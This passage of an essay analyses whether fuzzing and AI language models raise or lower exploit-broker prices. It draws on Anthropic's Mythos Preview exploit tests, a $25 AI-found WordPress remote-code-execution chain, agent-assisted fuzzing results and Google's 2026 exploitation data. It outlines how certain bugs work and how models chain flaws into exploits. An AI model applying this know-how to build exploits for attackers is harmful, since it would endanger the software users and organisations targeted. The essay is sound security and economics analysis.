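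Vlcek adds that better tools renew the supply of hard bugs. They make bugs that were hard to find easy and let the best searchers reach deeper ones, so the top price need not fall for long. This would explain why years of fuzzing did not find every bug in OpenSSL. He accepts that the number of bugs is finite but thinks they are far from running out.

His company, AISLE, sells AI bug discovery, and the essay closes by offering readers an audit of their code. That interest doesn't make him wrong, but the price he cites isn't enough to support his inference. It is the price of a finished exploit chain, which covers the bugs as well as the exploit-writing, the testing and the promise of exclusivity, so a rise doesn't show whether bugs or exploit writers have become scarcer. His report that different analysis tools find barely overlapping sets of flaws in the same code is more relevant, but he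 gives no figures for it.

When the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, it also said that reviewers have already found almost all the trivial bugs in heavily audited code (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The model found a flaw in FFmpeg, a much-fuzzed video library, that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed since 2010, which fits the shallow-bug explanation well. But Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so even a deep bug can be of little use to a seller.

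They bring up fuzzing for another purpose, to predict who will benefit from AI bug-finding. People once feared that large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster. They write that it did, but that fuzzers later became essential to defence through projects such as OSS-Fuzz. They expect language models to eventually favour defenders too, after a transition in which attackers could have the advantage.

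That comparison doesn't cover exploit prices, and a win for defenders wouldn't necessarily make exploits cheaper. If defenders fix the deeper bugs first, the remaining ones get scarcer and an exploit chain may cost more. If attackers get ahead during the transition, sellers have more bugs to build exploits from and prices may drop, so low prices could be a sign that defence is going badly.

### Hardening and government buyers

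Fuzzing was only one of the things that changed. Phone and browser makers also added sandboxes and memory protections, and Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the exploit trade who blamed rising prices on the complexity and time these added. Sellers have an obvious reason to say this, but the defenses do add work. When a sandbox makes an extra vulnerability necessary, the seller has to find it as well as exploit it, so these defenses raise the cost of discovery too.

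Early in BUSBY's history, hardening changed its developers' work without slowing it. Before 2007 they mostly exploited overruns on the stack, the simpler of two areas where programs keep data. Defenders concentrated their protections there, so the developers moved to the other area, the heap, until protections caught up around 2010. Ablon and Bogart found no change in the time needed to develop an exploit for such flaws. Phone defences have advanced a long way since, so the finding is weak evidence about the years when list prices rose fastest.

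On the demand side, RAND estimated in a separate report that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost one programme $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year if it keeps exactly five. The range is wide partly because it's uncertain how long the vulnerabilities the weapons rely on will last. A buyer planning on that scale could afford an exploit chain at the prices brokers advertise, though the estimate itself isn't an exploit price.

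Such a buyer must also replace the exploits it loses. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its vulnerabilities to disappear after 18 months through routine changes to the code, because customers then needed new exploits. Fuzzing by software makers could have the same effect, since each vulnerability they fix may disable an exploit that a government has already bought and send that government back to the market. The added demand would push prices up even if each replacement cost less to build.

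### What the price history cannot separate

Suppose the price of an exploit chain rose from $1 million to $3 million. Hardening and demand may have tripled the price while fuzzing had no effect. Without fuzzing, they could also have raised it to $6 million, and fuzzing halved that. Or they may have only doubled it, and fuzzing added the other $1 million by removing easy bugs. All three explanations fit the same prices, so choosing between them requires knowing what the chain would have cost if nobody had fuzzed the software.

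A comparison product could supply that figure if it had the same defences and the same buyers but much less fuzzing. Real products usually differ in more than one of these ways. In its 2024 price list, Crowdfense offered up to $3.5 million for a Safari exploit, slightly more than for Chrome, but the two browsers have different defences, and buyers want Safari exploits for different targets because Safari is built into every iPhone. Companies also tend to fuzz and harden the same products, the widely used ones that governments most want to break into. Even a perfect record of prices would therefore reflect the combined effect of fuzzing, defences and demand.

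In 2020, Zerodium reported a surplus of iPhone exploits. This is the closest example of a change in supply alone, but the surplus could have come from easier discovery, more people learning to write exploits, or a temporary weakness in Apple's defences. Researchers could distinguish these causes if they had records like BUSBY's that continued through the fuzzing years and included search time.

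## Are language models different from fuzzers in ways that matter for prices?

In March 2026 Thomas Ptacek, who had worked for 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, predicted in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that AI agents would drastically change the economics of exploit development within a few months. An agent is a language model that can run programs, look at the results and try again.

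He argues that some systems stayed safe partly because no expert had looked at them. Exploit developers used to study in detail how browsers draw fonts, because that knowledge helped them break into browsers, which were worth the trouble. Hardly anyone made the same effort for a hospital's printers or a regional bank's routers. An agent already has built-in knowledge of published code and documented kinds of flaw, can test whether an exploit works, and can keep searching without a break. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, attributes this ability to built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force.

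The comparison with fuzzing came up immediately on the forum Hacker News, where pedro84 (2026) posted the essay as *Vulnerability research is cooked*. One commenter recalled that fuzzers were also supposed to find all the bugs, and expected exploits to keep getting more expensive. Someone replying, apparently Ptacek himself, agreed that fuzzing had brought a surge of vulnerabilities and then a new floor, after which the work looked much as it had before. But he expected models to deliver working exploits as well, instead of the stacks of unverified crashes that fuzzers left behind. He also argued that a model works more like someone reading the code, while a fuzzer only registers whether a program crashed.

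Which of these differences matters more depends on whether sellers in the fuzzing years had too few deep bugs or too few people who could write exploits.

### Bugs that fuzzers missed

The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found is a good example of a bug that is easier to find by reading the code than by fuzzing. H.264 video divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and reserves one number to mean "no slice here yet". Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, and a real slice gets the reserved number only if a frame contains 65,536 of them. When that happens, FFmpeg treats an empty position as a real neighbour and writes outside its memory.

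Coverage feedback is little help with such a bug. A frame with 60,000 slices runs much the same code as a frame with ten, so a fuzzer can't tell that it is getting closer. Someone reading the code can see that the slice counter has no upper limit but the table of slice numbers does. Still, Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes.

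Language models can find bugs in code that has already been fuzzed, as well as in code nobody had fuzzed. Nicholas Carlini said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that, in an earlier project, his team took the harnesses from OSS-Fuzz and ran a language model on them instead of a fuzzer. That work contributed to the 500 zero-day vulnerabilities Anthropic announced.

Language models and fuzzers differ more clearly on logic bugs than on memory errors. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found ways to log in without a password or a second factor, ways for strangers to make themselves administrators, and a flaw in a cryptography library that let attackers bypass a certificate check. Most of these were still unfixed in April, so outsiders could not examine them. A logic bug produces no crash to prove that it is real, which makes a model's false alarms harder to filter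 out. The WordPress flaw described below is easier to assess because its details are public. It began with WordPress checking one request and then carrying out a different one, which caused no crash.

Team Atlanta made the most direct comparison by repeating its Jazzer test with language-model agents added. One agent discarded unpromising targets, another wrote inputs to reach the dangerous operations, and a third tried to trigger the flaw.

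| Method | Vulnerabilities triggered, of 54 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, large run | 8 | $3,264 |
| Jazzer and agents, GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 |
| Jazzer and agents, GLM-5 (open-source) | 35 | $392 |
| Jazzer and agents, 2025 flagship models | 37 to 41 | about $2,400 to $3,100 |

Seven of the vulnerabilities were found only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together. In one case, an agent built an archive file that was nearly right, and Jazzer's random changes fixed what was still wrong. "Triggered" means that an input set off the fuzzer's alarm, which is well short of an exploit. But a fivefold gap is hard to attribute to Team Atlanta's choice of test cases. Every model in the table is also now old.

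### Writing the exploit

In April 2026 Anthropic published two tests of exploit-writing. In the first, it asked models to exploit vulnerabilities that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, all fixed in the following version. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in another 29 cases.

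The second test used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, which Google had been fuzzing for years, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale, from an ordinary crash to a full hijack, in which the attacker decides what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced one crash above the second step. Mythos Preview achieved full hijacks of ten fully patched targets, or about one for every 700 entry points.

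Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their Firefox target imitated one browser process without the sandbox or other outer defences. An exploit that works there has passed only the first layer of a real browser, while brokers pay their top prices for exploits that pass all of them. Carlini and colleagues also describe a browser exploit that joined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes, but they withheld the details because the flaws had no fix. In at least one such case, people worked with the model to extend its first foothold into a full chain.

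A friend of Ptacek's at a large software company raised the same doubt about his essay, arguing that layered defences would keep exploits difficult even once vulnerabilities were easy to find. Ptacek thinks that, for an agent, four layers are the same problem repeated four times. Anthropic's Linux results partly support both views. Mythos Preview combined two to four vulnerabilities into working exploits nearly a dozen times, but those exploits only raised the privileges of someone already on the machine. It also found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them.

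Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack impossible without a further flaw from defences that only make it tedious. They expect the second kind to weaken because a model can work through the tedious steps. Making an exploit chain reliable is mostly tedious work, so models could cut costs most there. But neither of the April tests measured the reliability that buyers demand.

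Models may also turn some publicly reported kernel crashes into working exploits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. One exploit used a bug that syzkaller had reported as an illegal read but that also allowed writes. Zou and colleagues had looked for this kind of understated report in 2021. Another exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while RAND had earlier estimated the labour for an average exploit at nearly $13,000.

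These exploits targeted n-days, and in a few cases the model used published exploit guides. The two exploits Anthropic described in detail also need a permission that most hardened machines disable. They are better evidence that writing exploits has become cheap than that the exploits themselves are worth much.

The person Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows raised a different objection. This researcher expects agents to produce working zero-days in nearly everything, but only as variations on published techniques. Many techniques have never been written down, and a model may not be able to rediscover them. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, agrees that the question is open for zero-days that sell for $1 million or more, but adds that most hacking doesn't need them. Ptacek answers that most exploit development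 isn't new science, and that his own most consequential findings tended to be boring. He may well be right about most exploit development, but list prices rose most for the products where secret techniques matter most.

Later models have already weakened the sandbox objection. XBOW's Chrome exploit chain targeted a real browser and used an OpenAI model that anyone could buy access to, though people still directed the work.

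### A $25 exploit and a $500,000 offer

In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for vulnerabilities in the WordPress source code. He adapted his instructions from a prompt that OpenAI had used on a mathematical conjecture, told the model that a vulnerability existed, and asked for up to four agents to work for at least six hours. They found a flaw that let any visitor read a site's database. Kues then asked whether an attacker could use the flaw to run code on the server, and about four hours later the model had found a way to do it.

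Developing the whole exploit took just over ten hours and half of a week's allowance on a $200 monthly subscription, or about $25. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) compares that with a broker's offer of $500,000, which is 20,000 times as much. ("RCE" is remote code execution, the ability to run one's own code on someone else's machine.) Kues wrote that no researcher could have found and finished the exploit chain in ten hours without AI.

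The $25 doesn't include Kues's time or expertise. He spent the next day working out what the model had done, and he already knew which shortcuts models take and how to forbid them. The $25 is also the cost of a search that succeeded. In Anthropic's work on the operating system OpenBSD, the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but the thousand runs together cost nearly $20,000. At a similar ratio, Kues's $25 would correspond to about $10,000 of searching, which is still only 2% of the offer.

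The $500,000 is a list price, and Searchlight reported the flaw to WordPress instead of selling it. The offer would not have lasted if many people could have found such a flaw. It was made when WordPress's core software had gone almost a decade without a comparable one. The case shows that an exploit's price can stay far above the cost of producing it until competitors learn how cheap it has become to produce.

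### How prices could fall

The simplest way for prices to fall is for more people to sell exploits, and those sellers are easiest to see in WordPress. In November, a journalist with no coding experience described using two free models to find a critical flaw, in six hours, in a WordPress plug-in used by more than 40,000 sites (Otto, 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). Flaws in plug-ins were always easier to find than flaws in the core, but the core had 34 security fixes in under 12 weeks from mid-July, according to News Wire's *AI finds WordPress flaws faster, NZ sites must patch in hours* (2026).

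Michał Zalewski, who wrote AFL, regards language models as a fundamental shift rather than a repeat of fuzzing. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), he said that buyers might be able to get zero-days for less. One of the hosts doubted that extra supply would change much, because demand had always been the limit and the governments that wanted Chrome exploits already had them. Even if demand limits how many exploits people will use, a buyer who needs only one can still pay less for it if five sellers are offering one.

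Bug collisions could also push prices down. If everybody searches with the same few models, they may all find the same bugs, and a seller can no longer promise exclusivity. In its own searches, Anthropic told each agent to start from a different file so that they wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. Separate parties have also found the same bugs. Searchlight Cyber's team used AI to find several critical flaws in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, and then learned that attackers had been exploiting one of them for two months (*wp2shell*, 2026). In August the security company Wiz used Google and OpenAI models to find a serious flaw in the programming language PHP. More than one company had reported the group of PHP flaws by the time they became public in October, according to a timeline that Willison quotes, but the companies may not all have found the same ones.

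Exploits may also stop working sooner. In *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a New York security firm, coined the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that frontier models search so heavily that a buyer must expect somebody else to find it soon. D'Antoine adds that a buyer may worry about how the seller found it, because another company's model could have exposed it.

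Suppose an agency values access to a phone at $100,000 a month. An exploit chain that should last 24 months is worth up to $2.4 million to the agency, and one that should last six months is worth up to $600,000. If the six-month chain costs $300,000 to build, the trade continues at a lower price. If it costs $1 million, no seller will build it unless the agency pays more per month. A shorter life lowers prices only where building has also become cheap. D'Antoine expects the half-day market to swing between too much supply and too little.

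### How prices could rise

Defenders have the same models as attackers. Zalewski called vulnerability research symmetrical in this respect, since Google, Apple and Microsoft can search their own products with whatever attackers use. He thought a model would not find an endless supply of zero-days in OpenSSH, a carefully written program for remote logins, but would find a respectable number in software that already had exploitable bugs every year.

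Long chains are most affected by this, because one fix can break them. A commenter in the Hacker News thread imagined a chain of three vulnerabilities in which the first and last are very hard to find and the middle one is only moderately hard. An ordinary model finds the middle one, the maker fixes it, and the chain stops working. If each of the three vulnerabilities independently has a 90% chance of lasting a year, the chain has a 73% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the chain's chance falls to 12.5%. A seller can repair the chain only if there is a substitute left to find.

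The size of this effect depends on whether bugs run out. On the Linux news site LWN, in a discussion of Ptacek's essay, one reader hoped that people were reporting kernel bugs faster than programmers were writing new ones, and so clearing a long backlog. In *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) argued that this would last only if developers checked new code just as thoroughly before accepting it. If they do, sellers of kernel exploits will have a shrinking stock, at least until the next model finds deeper bugs.

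### What attackers used in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 of the year's vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher.

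Google attributed the rise to faster use of high-risk flaws, not to "a flood of new zero-days". Its researchers thought attackers might be using models to study patches and announcements, because that was easier than finding something new. In February, for instance, an AI agent's discovery led to the disclosure of a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the disclosure, and five more within a week. Exploit code for the WordPress flaw was public within hours of the fix on 17 July, and mass attacks had begun by 19 July. In September, attackers took only hours to exploit another WordPress flaw (Arghire, 2026, *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure*).

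Cheap n-days, which exploit flaws that have already been patched, compete with zero-days. A criminal who can turn a patch into an exploit in a day has little reason to buy a zero-day if victims take a month to install the patch. Demand for zero-days in office software and websites could therefore fall even while their supply grows. But most phones and browsers update automatically, so an agency that wants to break into a particular person's phone will usually still need a zero-day.

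Google's figures are weaker evidence about that end of the market. Many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of companies, including the router maker Totolink and the database company Oracle. The exploitation count also includes only detected attacks, and governments pay extra for phone exploits that leave no trace.
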